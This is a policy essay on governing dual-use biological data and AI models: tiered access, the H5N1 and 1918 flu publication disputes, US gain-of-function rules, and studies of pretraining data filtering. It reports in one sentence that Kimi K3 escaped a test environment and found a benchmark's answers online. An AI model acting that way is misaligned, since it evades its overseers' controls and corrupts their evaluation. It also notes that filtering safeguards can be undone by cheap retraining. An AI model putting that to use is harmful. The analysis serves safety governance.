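A model that predicts whether a protein will bind to other molecules might be at level 1. One trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens, and checked against new experiments on their variants, might be at level 4. (Other researchers have proposed similar tiers for pathogen data.)

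The checks also become stricter in steps. A legitimate user might need only an institutional email address or a reasonable explanation of where they work. To show a reason for access, they might also have to join a video call or produce a passport, and point to their publications. Someone with a specific project might have to supply grant documents or name a colleague who can confirm it. Carter and Butchello borrowed much of this from companies that make DNA to order, which already check their customers.

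The framework's weakest part is that it lets approved users have the full model even at level 4. The licence would forbid them to share it, and Carter and Butchello suggest that developers could keep the weights on protected servers that prevent downloading. Without such servers, the risk grows with every copy. If each approved user has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the weights, by accident or on purpose, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% after 1,000 approvals and about 63% after 10,000. These odds are tolerable for a genetic database, where one leak usually exposes the participants in one study, but a single leak of a dangerous model could make it available to everyone. Approved users should therefore get only hosted access to the most dangerous models.

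Hosting costs money and somebody has to check the applicants, which is manageable for a large AI company but hard for a university laboratory that has built a biological model. A University of Virginia academic adds in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) that promotion committees reward scientists for publishing their code and weights, but that most wouldn't give similar credit for a restricted release. Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for shared platforms, but note that foreign scientists might be reluctant to use one run by the US government. That worry seems reasonable after the NIH's 2025 ban.

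### Deadlines, reasons and appeals

An AI developer or regulator could borrow most of dbGaP's process by sorting models by risk, checking applicants' identities and plans, and having them sign an agreement that also binds their employer. But the biologists' delays would matter more in AI, where the best open-weight model may be only about three months behind the best hosted one. If a hospital's security team waited that long for an approved-user model, attackers might already be able to download something similar. Dementias Platform UK's 28 days would be a better target than dbGaP's several months, and an urgent request from a defender should take a few days. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the request should pass to another reviewer instead of lapsing.

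Eligibility rules also need care. dbGaP can require applicants to be professors because most of its users work at universities, but many good security researchers work alone or for tiny firms and would fail a test based on rank or a famous employer. Carter and Butchello's interviewees had a similar concern about scientists in poorer countries, and one wanted a person rather than an automated check to assess the evidence.

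Applicants should also be able to learn what the restricted version of a model does before they apply, so they don't repeat the Santa Cruz team's experience. A public list of approved organisations and their purposes, like dbGaP's, would let outsiders see whether a developer was favouring its business partners. Some defenders would have good reason not to reveal what they were testing, so the list might have to omit details or appear after a delay.

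The biologists' schemes are a bad model for appeals. The NIH's agreement lets the agency reject a request or end a project "for any reason at NIH's discretion", and it describes no way to challenge the decision. A public agency at least answers to Congress and its auditors. An AI company that runs its own scheme may have to decide whether to admit a competitor, or a researcher who has embarrassed it. Anyone it refuses or cuts off should get a written reason and be able to appeal to a body outside the company. In an emergency, the company should be able to suspend a user before explaining why, but the appeal should then have a short deadline, and the outside body should be able to restore access.

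## Withholding results that could be misused

A data access committee protects the people whose records are in a data set, but it can do little about a result that is dangerous to everyone, such as a paper that helps one laboratory design a vaccine and could help another build a weapon. Biologists call this dual-use research, meaning legitimate work whose results could also be used to cause serious harm. Since 2003, leading journals have reserved the right to cut or refuse such papers. They have hardly ever used that right, and in the best-known case they eventually printed the papers in full.

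### The editors' statement and the advisory board

In autumn 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. Scientists and politicians began to ask whether journals were printing information that terrorists could use. On 9 January 2003 the National Academy of Sciences held a workshop on the question in Washington, and the next day a group of editors, scientists and officials met separately to discuss a response.

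In *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security*, the Journal Editors and Authors Group (2003) accepted that an editor may sometimes conclude that a paper's potential harm outweighs its benefits, and said that the paper should then "be modified, or not be published". The signers included the editors of *Nature*, *Science* and PNAS, as well as Eckard Wimmer, whose laboratory had recently built a poliovirus from its published sequence.

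The signers also promised to publish papers in enough detail for others to reproduce the work. Both promises are hard to keep together because the details that let a rival scientist check an experiment also let a terrorist repeat it. The signers could not define the dangerous information either. Ronald Atlas, the president of the American Society for Microbiology, told The Washington Post (2003) that "you know it when you see it". Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, gave the example of a paper on how fast an infection spreads, which could help officials plan a quarantine and help an attacker evade it.

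An editor can judge the virology in such a paper but knows little about what terrorists are planning. The US government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which could help. The board first met in 2005, according to a National Academies timeline. It consists of outside experts who give non-binding advice to the health department and other agencies. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* points out that reviewing individual papers wasn't officially part of the board's job.

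The government had also limited its own powers. Under NSDD-189, a 1985 presidential directive, scientists should be free to publish their research unless the government has classified it.

### The 1918 influenza virus

The board received its first two papers in 2005. Researchers had pieced together the genetic sequence of the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic, and a team at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had used it to rebuild the virus. Fauci and Gerberding (2005), in *Unmasking the 1918 Influenza Virus*, put the pandemic's death toll at about 50 million. *Nature* planned to publish the sequence, and *Science* planned to publish a study of the rebuilt virus in mice.

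*Science* consulted the heads of the CDC, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases and the government's Office of Biotechnology Activities. All of them thought that the benefits far outweighed the risks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*. (The CDC's director was hardly a neutral judge, since the agency's own scientists had rebuilt the virus.)

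At the last minute the health secretary, Michael Leavitt, insisted that the advisory board examine the work too. American Scientist's *The Fear of the Known* reports that late objections from Leavitt and government agencies nearly stopped publication. But the board recommended publishing both papers in full, and they came out on 6 and 7 October 2005.

The board's review changed nothing, and perhaps couldn't have. Kennedy wrote afterwards that *Science* could and would have published the paper whatever the board decided, because the research wasn't classified. Paul Keim, a board member, later wished the board had had more time. The 1918 papers raised many of the questions that came back six years later, and Keim thought a fuller discussion might have influenced policy.

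### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but it has killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. Until 2011 nobody knew whether it could spread easily between mammals. Two NIH-funded teams then produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study human influenza. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin and the University of Tokyo sent its paper to *Nature*.

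The advisory board received both manuscripts in October 2011. According to official statements reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the board unanimously advised the journals to print the general conclusions and leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. It called this an unprecedented recommendation in the life sciences. The health department agreed, and on 20 December it announced that it had asked the authors and editors to follow the advice. It also said the government was working on a way to give the full details to people with a legitimate need for them.

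The journals held the papers back voluntarily. On 20 January 2012 the two teams and other influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in this type of experiment. In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, where they read the full and redacted versions under tight security. The group favored full publication on public-health grounds, after the public had been given a proper explanation and experts had reviewed the safety questions. It concluded that redaction would not work for these two papers.

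The board met again on 29 and 30 March. By then Kawaoka and Fouchier had revised their manuscripts, and members could question the two researchers directly. This time the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some further revision. The government accepted the advice in April. The papers appeared in May and June, about eight months after the board first received them.

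The board reversed itself partly because it had better evidence. In the autumn it had feared that the papers would help people make a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. According to the majority, the mutations in the revised papers did not seem to produce such a virus. The members also heard new evidence, some of it unpublished, that the details could help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses.

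The lack of alternatives probably mattered as well. The government had failed to build its channel for sharing the details, so the board was effectively choosing between publishing everything and publishing a summary that health officials would find much less useful. Richards's *Flu Review Criticized* reported that Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, wrote to the NIH in April to criticise the process. Osterholm thought the organisers had picked an agenda and speakers likely to produce the result they got.

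The board's majority said that it would have had to reconsider a paper describing a virus that was both lethal and airborne. But if the second review had confirmed the board's original fear, the government still would have had no way to get the details to the laboratories that needed them.

### Why the need-to-know plan failed

Under the plan, laboratories that track bird flu would learn which genetic changes to look for, and everyone else would read a summary. Participants at the Geneva meeting asked who would qualify, which organisation would choose them, how to send the information securely and whether the recipients could keep it secret. They had no good answers and didn't think anyone could set up such a system quickly enough to be useful.

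The first difficulty was that many people needed to know the details, in both human and animal health and in many countries, including poor ones where H5N1 was circulating. If the government had kept the list of recipients short enough to protect the secret, it would have left out many of the people best placed to spot a dangerous strain. Both teams had also used well-known methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could probably have worked out what was missing.

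Withholding the results also created a diplomatic problem. Indonesia's refusal to share virus samples, which had helped to bring about GISAID, had also led to years of negotiation at the WHO. In May 2011 its member states agreed that countries would share influenza viruses and that recipients would share the benefits. Both teams had got their original samples through the WHO's network. A country that supplied viruses but couldn't read the results would have had good reason to stop supplying them. The advisory board also worried in March that other countries would see the United States as withholding useful health information.

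Export law was a further obstacle, because redacting details could make it legally harder to share them with the people the plan was meant to serve. American export rules cover technical information as well as goods, but they largely exempt research that scientists publish openly. Once the researchers had agreed to keep details out of print, that exemption might no longer apply. An American scientist might then have needed a licence to email the details to a colleague in Vietnam, or even to show them to a foreign student in the same laboratory. The government warned in a footnote to its dual-use policy of March 2012 that restricting publication could have implications under these laws.

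Even after the American board had cleared the full paper, a Dutch ministry could have stopped it. The Dutch government told Fouchier that sending the manuscript to *Science* was an export that required a licence under European law. He applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in April 2012. Erasmus went to court to argue that basic research shouldn't need one. It lost in 2013, and in 2015 an appeal court set that judgment aside without settling the question.

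### Whether publication was right

The best argument for withholding the details of the H5N1 research was that the main finding alone provided most of the warning. Once governments knew that the virus could adapt to mammals, they had reason to improve their vaccines and surveillance. The methods were less useful to them but might save a hostile government or a skilled terrorist a good deal of work. Publication was also irreversible, and the board feared an epidemic of a virus to which people had no immunity.

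Supporters of publication could reply that a health official can't look for a mutation without knowing what it is. Other scientists also needed the methods to check whether the results were right, since a false result might lead officials to watch for the wrong mutations. Some virologists feared that one redaction would make the next one easier, until journals were routinely censoring useful work.

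The disagreement depends largely on numbers that nobody had. Suppose that publishing the details adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of a man-made pandemic as deadly as that of 1918. With 50 million deaths, the expected loss is 500 lives. Now suppose that there is a 1% chance of a natural pandemic of the same size, and that the details would help health officials reduce its death toll by 0.1%. The expected gain is also 500 lives. If either estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, one side is clearly right, and both estimates could be wrong by much more than that.

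Nobody has publicly traced an attack to any of these papers, but that is very weak evidence that publishing them was safe. A 1% chance of catastrophe would have been an enormous risk to accept, yet the catastrophe would probably not have happened.

The 1918 decision looks less careful in hindsight. Those papers concerned a virus that had certainly caused a pandemic, while the revised H5N1 papers described no virus that was both highly lethal and airborne. However, descendants of the 1918 virus had circulated for decades, so many people probably had some immunity to it. That may be enough to justify publication, but the decision deserved more than a last-minute review. The March decision on H5N1 seems right given what the board knew then, though the vote on Fouchier's paper was close enough that a slightly more dangerous result might well have changed the outcome.

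### The botulinum toxin

In October 2013, scientists at the California Department of Public Health reported in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* that bacteria from a baby with botulism made an apparently new type of botulinum toxin. In their tests, existing antitoxins did not work well against it. The journal would normally have required the authors to deposit the toxin gene's sequence in GenBank. After the authors consulted several federal agencies, the editors let them withhold the sequence until a treatment was available.

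This exception was much neater than the one proposed for H5N1. It covered a single item, allowed the rest to be published and specified the event that would end it. But other laboratories couldn't check the alarming claim without the strain or the sequence, and the claim turned out to be largely wrong. The sequence was in GenBank by the end of 2014, a little over a year after the papers appeared. In 2015 a team led by CDC scientists reported that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin after all.

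The secrecy was to end when a treatment was found. This condition was flawed, because outsiders could hardly look for a treatment, or discover that they already had one, without the withheld material. As a result, the secrecy probably lasted longer than it needed to. Under an exception like this, a few independent laboratories should get the withheld material on the first day, so that they can test whether it is as dangerous as it seems.

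### From reviewing research to refusing to fund it

The H5N1 dispute pushed the US government to look for dangerous research before it reached a journal. On 29 March 2012, the day the board began its second review, the government issued a policy on "dual use research of concern". It covered projects that combined one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins with one of seven kinds of experiment, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. The funding agency had to decide whether someone could directly misuse the results to do widespread harm. If so, it worked out a plan with the researchers to reduce the risk. If no plan could reduce the risk enough, the agency could ask the researchers to redact their results voluntarily, classify the research or stop paying for it.

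A second policy, in 2014, gave universities similar duties. The rules still might not have covered the botulinum case. The toxin was on the list, but the California team had found it in a patient, and discovering a natural strain isn't obviously one of the seven kinds of experiment.

In October 2014 the government also paused funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. It lifted the pause in 2017 and sent the riskiest proposals to a health department panel. According to Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. Reason also accuses the NIH of funding gain-of-function work on coronaviruses in Wuhan during the pause and never sending it to the panel. NIH officials denied that the work met their definition. The panel saw only what the funding agencies chose to refer,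 so it couldn't settle such disputes.

In May 2024 the government announced a broader policy that combined the earlier ones, and gave universities a year to prepare. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to replace it. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied how biosafety staff judged the policy, describe it as "then quickly rescinded". The NIH stopped supporting "dangerous gain-of-function research" by foreign groups in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight. It suspended other such research until a new policy was ready, according to a notice quoted by the University of Maine.

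The order asked for that policy within 120 days, but the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) took more than 14 months and is dated 20 July 2026. Its seven kinds of dangerous result are almost word for word the seven from 2012. In 2012 they applied to 15 pathogens and toxins and triggered a review, but they now apply to any biological agent, and a project can't receive federal money if the result could seriously harm society. Borderline projects go to a single independent review body, which should normally give its advice within 90 days. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

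One of the seven is recreating an extinct pathogen. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, gives the example of the 1918 virus, which government scientists rebuilt in 2005. The government would now refuse to fund that work.

The policy says much less about finished papers. It says journals "should consider" creating their own review procedures, and editors "could consider" stricter checks than ordinary peer review. More than 23 years after the editors' statement, it is still mainly an editor who decides whether to print an unclassified paper. The ban also leaves out most privately funded research, and the policy notes that stopping such research would take new legislation.

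Scientists have criticised the policy for being vague. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, told reporters it could turn out too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought it would discourage all research on infectious disease. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology argued for spending money on safe facilities and training instead of banning research that might prevent disease.

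The 2025 suspension remains in force under the new policy until the agencies have issued their guidance and set up the review body, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The review body was due by 18 October 2026, and the policy sets two deadlines for guidance, 17 November 2026 and 16 January 2027. By September 2026, the temporary suspension had lasted 16 months. About 40 projects were still on hold that month, according to Huxiu, and roughly half of them concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

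### When to review a model

The H5N1 review came after the viruses had been made and several people outside the laboratories had read the papers. The advisory board wrote that funders and institutions should deal with such problems early in the research, well before a manuscript is ready. A rule that requires review of an AI model only when its developer is about to publish the weights would repeat this mistake. By then the developer has paid for the training and perhaps announced a date, and a thief or a careless employee may already have copied the weights.

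Early review is difficult because reviewers have to predict the result. The paused tuberculosis projects suggest that a broad prediction can easily hold up work that is probably harmless. A model's abilities may be even harder to predict before it is trained. The early check should therefore cover questions the developer can already answer, such as how it will protect the weights and which dangerous abilities it will test for. The decision on release should wait until testers have used the finished model.

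Biology's new rules won't do this for AI, because the 2026 policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research, including building models that design new biological agents, unless it involves a country or institution of concern. The policy covers a design once a federally funded researcher plans to make it in a laboratory. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites researchers who say that developers often release biological AI models without basic safety assessments. Tom Inglesby, who signed the editors' statement in 2003 and now directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know someone is reviewing the most powerful American models for national security risks.

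### Who decides, and when the exception ends

It is hard to say who decided to publish the H5N1 papers, because the board advised, the health department agreed, the editors waited, the WHO's experts gave an opinion and the Dutch government issued a licence. This worked because everyone was willing to wait. An AI company might not wait if a competitor were about to release a similar model, so a rule should name one body whose decision binds the developer.

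The rule should also name the event that would end the exception. In the botulinum case, "until a treatment is available" was a good start. For a model that is unusually good at breaking into computers, the exception might last until the owners of the most important systems have patched them or, as with any delay, until an equally capable model is public.

A regulator may also miss its deadline, as happened with the replacement for the 2024 policy. Automatic release is a sensible default for an ordinary delay, but reckless once testers have found a serious hazard. In that case, the decision should pass to a more senior official or a court, also with a short deadline.

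### Preparing a channel for partial disclosure

Nobody can reliably remove one dangerous ability from a finished set of weights the way an editor can cut a page from a paper. Some developers instead try to prevent the ability from forming by leaving material out of the training data. The closest equivalent to a redacted paper is hosted access with safeguards, which, unlike the H5N1 plan, doesn't require anyone to send the sensitive material abroad.

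The test results are more like the H5N1 details. Suppose a testing institute finds a way around a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. The public should know that the safeguards failed. Other developers need to know how they failed in order to check their own models, and the institute's counterparts abroad need to know too, but a criminal would find the full report just as useful.

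Before the discovery, the institute needs a list of recipients, secrecy agreements and a secure way to send the report, and its lawyers should know which parts would need an export licence. The health department announced its plan for sharing the H5N1 details in December 2011, and by February the experts in Geneva had concluded that it could not be ready in time. The AI institutes could avoid such a delay by sending one another a harmless report through the whole system, including licensing, before they have a dangerous one to share.

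## Restricting the training data instead of the model

A developer who wants to publish a model's weights without spreading a dangerous ability can try to stop the model from acquiring it. The usual method is pretraining data filtering, which removes chosen material from the data before training starts. In February 2026 a group of scientists and lawyers proposed intervening earlier, by restricting the most dangerous new biological data so that most developers never get them. Their plan would be a deliberate exception to the open data deposition that journals and funders spent decades making compulsory.

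### What biological models learn from

The editors who first required accession numbers had human readers in mind, but the same archives are now also used to train AI models. AlphaFold 3 was trained on the Protein Data Bank, and the ESM family of models was trained on protein sequences. Evo 2, which can predict and generate DNA, was trained on genome sequences.

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) predicts that biological AI tools will still need large data sets. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of that report, says good data sets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. Those areas also have some of the oldest data-deposition rules, and the two are probably connected.

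General-purpose models may be learning from these data too. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, Tu (2026) gave chatbots the beginning of little-studied bacterial proteins and tested whether they could predict the next amino acid. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 could, even for 56 proteins that first became public after the models' training data ended. Fable 5.2 beat every open protein model in the comparison. Other companies' leading chatbots showed no such ability.

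Most of the public data are sequences, which don't show what each stretch does. Functional data link a change in the sequence to its effect, for instance on how well a virus spreads or escapes the immune system. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who co-wrote the February proposal, explained the difference in the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Bioinfohazards*. Sequencing has become so cheap that biologists have far more sequences than they understand. Functional data are expensive because someone has to do the experiments.

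That expense is one reason the group chose to restrict data. Academics routinely share biological models and modify each other's, and Pannu thought restricting the models themselves would probably be intractable. If the dangerous data were hard to get, researchers could keep sharing most models openly.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) published the proposal in *Science* as *Biological data governance in an age of AI*. The proposal grew out of a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where geneticists discussed the safety of recombinant DNA. More than 100 researchers at the anniversary meeting endorsed controls on data to prevent harmful uses of AI. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) describe the scheme in more detail in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*.

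It sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to what an AI model could probably learn from them:

| Level | What a model could learn | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | A managed account |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Proof of identity |
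| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use |
| BDL-4 | What makes a variant of a potential pandemic virus more dangerous than known natural forms | Screening in advance |

The BDL names come from the biosafety levels that laboratories use, but the two systems don't correspond. Nobody has counted, but Pannu guessed that about 99% of biological data would stay at BDL-0 and that the top levels would affect a few dozen laboratories at most.

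At BDL-3 and BDL-4, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data. They would send their code to the system, and only checked results would leave. OpenSAFELY already lets researchers study English health records this way. If someone trained a model on highly hazardous data there, the weights would have to stay inside, much as the NIH now restricts models trained on controlled human genomes. A system like this might have provided the missing channel for sharing the H5N1 details.

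The controls would cover only new data. Pannu considers it impossible to remove existing data from the internet. The group expects governments and foundations to pay for very large new data sets, now that AI has made such data more valuable. It wants rules in place before those data exist.

BDL-1 looks too broad for a scheme that is meant to be narrow. It appears to require an account for access to the sequence of every newly discovered plant virus. GenBank and its partners allow no restrictions on use, so the sequences would have to go in another repository, and journals would have to accept that repository's identifiers. The benefit would be small, because a model can already learn the general patterns from older public sequences. A drafter could reasonably leave BDL-1 data open and concentrate on functional data at the higher levels.

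### Four lessons from earlier oversight

Bloomfield and colleagues based their plan for running the scheme on four principles, each a response to a past failure in American research oversight.

1. **Rules should be easy to apply.** Policies on dual-use research ask scientists whether an experiment can be "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, and different people may answer differently.
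2. **A neutral body should enforce them.** The NIH has often both funded research and overseen it, then passed much of the oversight to committees at the universities doing the work.
3. **Decisions should have deadlines and appeals.** The group's example is the NIH's data access committees, with their long waits and lack of appeals.
4. **Everyone should have to comply.** Rules attached to grants leave out laboratories that don't take government money.

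The group wants Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would write the classification rules and revise them regularly. Researchers would classify their data before collecting them, ideally with a simple tool from the board, and a local or regional committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline. The board would review the most worrying experiments itself. A researcher who disagreed with a ruling could appeal to an independent body.

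The scheme doesn't yet meet its own first principle. Its levels cover data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model certain things, a phrase the group criticises in older policies. The authors admit that their categories are preliminary and expect the board to replace them with lists of virus families, kinds of data and quantities.

Two of the principles could also be expensive to follow. A secure system with enough computing power to train AI models costs far more than a secure file server, so the group asks Congress to pay for building one and suggests usage fees to keep it running. If Congress did nothing, the NIH could impose an early version through its grants, but that would leave out private laboratories again.

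### Would it have slowed the response to COVID-19?

Scientists openly shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus's spike protein attached to human cells, and vaccine makers were choosing their designs. In March 2026, the University of Virginia academic who had compared the BDL scheme with NTI's tiers for biological tools asked how the scheme would have affected this work. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) suggests that many of the early experiments would have produced BDL-3 or even BDL-4 data.

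Bloomfield and colleagues had anticipated the problem, and their proposal would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a significant outbreak, because sharing such data quickly can save many lives. But somebody has to decide when an outbreak is significant. In January 2020 nobody knew how far the virus would spread, and an expert panel might not have met before the data were needed.

In the podcast, which came out shortly before the objection, Pannu said that designing the vaccine on a computer was very fast and that the slow parts were clinical trials, regulation and distribution. So a short delay in getting data might not have delayed the vaccine by much, but a week could matter a good deal for diagnostic tests and early public-health measures.

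Pannu also said that vaccine designers knew to target the spike protein because of years of research on the earlier SARS virus. Under the BDL scheme, some of that research might have been restricted when it was new. Established vaccine laboratories would probably have had approval already, but a scientist who first turned to coronaviruses in January 2020 probably wouldn't have.

The exception would work better if it started automatically, for instance when a health authority confirmed that a new pathogen was infecting people. The board could restore restrictions if the outbreak turned out to be minor, but it couldn't recall data that was already public, so automatic release should probably cover data on the natural virus and exclude data on more dangerous laboratory-made variants. Approved laboratories could still study those variants.

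### What happens when developers leave data out

Restricting training data makes sense only if models need the withheld data. A model that was capable enough in biology might infer the withheld data from the rest, and until recently nobody had good evidence on whether this was possible.

The developers of ESM3 and Evo 2 both wanted to publish their models without helping people design viruses. EvolutionaryScale, the company behind ESM3, left a large set of viral proteins out of the training data for the model's open version. It also trained a version with those proteins for comparison. The open version was substantially worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but about as good with other proteins.

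Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Pannu, who worked on this, said the model's performance on the relevant virus tasks was effectively random. But the team didn't train an unfiltered Evo 2, so it is unclear how much better the model would have done with those genomes.

In October 2026, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, reported a much more systematic test. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute. (Maiwald and one of the senior authors, Oliver Crook, had also helped write the more detailed BDL paper.)

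The researchers trained protein models from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using the design of an earlier model, ESM-2. These models learn by predicting hidden amino acids in proteins. Some were trained on the full collection of proteins, and others on one of several filtered versions. The filters ranged from removing only the proteins of human-infecting viruses to removing all viral proteins and their close relatives. Models of the same size had the same amount of training, so any difference between them should have come mainly from the missing data.

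The team then tested how well the models could fill in hidden amino acids in unfamiliar proteins, rank mutations by their effects, and identify distant parts of a protein chain that touch when it folds. For the mutation test, the researchers scored each ranking against laboratory measurements, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins and barely changed it on other proteins. The reduction was greater for larger models, because unfiltered models improved on viral proteins as they got larger, while filtered models improved much less. From the smallest model to the largest, the score for viral mutations rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071, or 36% as much, with viral proteins removed. For other proteins, the improvement with filtering was 99% as large as without it. The largest filtered model was also 2.8 percentage points worse than the unfiltered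 one at finding contacts in viral proteins, but slightly better at finding them in other proteins.

The filter's effect varied a lot between virus families. Most of the average loss came from one family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered models had handled best. On the mutation test, retroviruses were the only family for which the researchers could be confident that the largest model had got worse. A regulator who saw only the average could easily think the filter protects against viruses on which it had hardly changed the models' performance.

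The study also had ordinary limits. The researchers trained each model only once and used a single design, which is already relatively weak on viruses. They tested whether a model could make predictions about viral proteins, which is very different from testing whether it could help someone cause harm.

### Putting the data back

The researchers then trained the filtered models further on the viral proteins they had left out, which restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took less than $80 of computing.

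The cost rose somewhat faster than model size. If that pattern continued, restoring a model ten times as large would cost perhaps one or two thousand dollars. That might deter someone casually curious, but not a terrorist group capable of using the restored model.

AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason they could safely publish weights. The $80 figure makes that a weak reason when the missing data are public. Wei, Siegel and Henderson raise the same concern about open-weight models such as Evo 2 in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*.

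Filtering training data is still among the most durable known safeguards for open-weight models. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed text on dual-use biology from the training data of general-purpose language models. The models kept their other abilities and withstood retraining on up to 300 million tokens, or fragments of text, meant to undo the filter. Maiwald and colleagues note that safeguards added after training take far less computing to undo, but they estimate that someone with suitable data could reverse even the *Deep Ignorance* filter for under $100.

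The $80 covers only computing, not the cost of finding the data, which was low because most viral sequences are public. If the missing data had been new measurements held by a few approved laboratories, an attacker would have had to steal them or repeat the experiments. Repeating them would take a laboratory, trained staff and probably months of work, so the price of computing would hardly matter.

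Another result of the study is encouraging for the BDL scheme. When the researchers removed only some virus families from the training data, the models mostly did worse on those families and about as well as before on the others. So the models seem to have needed examples from a family to do well on it. If that holds for functional data too, restricting a small amount of it could limit the abilities that depend on it without making the models much worse at anything else.

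### Why hacking is harder to leave out

Filtering has had more modest effects in general-purpose models. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. This reduced the model's lead over random guessing by a third on a test of dangerous knowledge, without harming its useful abilities.

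Moonshot tried something similar for hacking with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company removed material related to cyberattacks from training, so that its open-weight release wouldn't push the limits of what freely available models can do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's in-house test, in which a model has to exploit real software flaws:

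| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. The released model is still far better at hacking than the one British and American testers examined in July.

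Timing may be part of the reason. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model is Kimi K3 with a great deal of additional training. Leaving material out of that training couldn't remove what Kimi K3 had already learned.

A more basic difficulty is that hacking overlaps with ordinary programming. A model that can find and repair a fault in a large program has much of what it needs to exploit one. Kimi K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents, and Moonshot could hardly have removed everything that helped with hacking from the training data without losing that performance. Hacking has no equivalent of BDL-4 data, which is a small collection from a few dozen laboratories that a regulator could restrict.

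On this test, the cuts achieved Moonshot's stated aim of not raising the limit of what open models can do. Kimi K3.1 Pro came in slightly below DeepSeek's model, which it would have beaten without the cuts. But a competitor that doesn't make similar cuts can raise the limit at any time.

A filtered general-purpose model may also be able to look up what it never learned. Maiwald and colleagues point out that a model can use information supplied with the question. A capable agent may even find that information unprompted. Constantin recounts that in August 2026, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment and found a benchmark's answers online. Restricting data at the source helps because an agent can't download data that aren't on the internet.

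### How long the data would stay scarce

Data controls could therefore make open-weight release considerably safer for specialised biological models, if the restricted data are new, expensive to produce and hard to replace. They could do much less about viral sequences that are already public, and almost nothing about hacking.

Keeping the data scarce would be difficult, because a single leak could undo the control permanently. A trusted research environment reduces that risk because users never have a copy, but the laboratory that did the experiments may still have one. Private laboratories and other countries would also have to take part. According to the summary of a podcast with Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026), *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, the United States could make a useful start by itself, since it generates most of the high-level data. But Bloomfield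 and colleagues accept that in the long run every country with significant biological laboratories would need similar rules.

Experiments may also get cheaper. Pannu described the hope that AI agents will eventually design experiments, have robots carry them out and learn from the results. This would greatly benefit medicine, but it would also let more people produce functional data themselves. In early 2026, Pannu thought such systems were a long way off because people still had to carry samples between benches.

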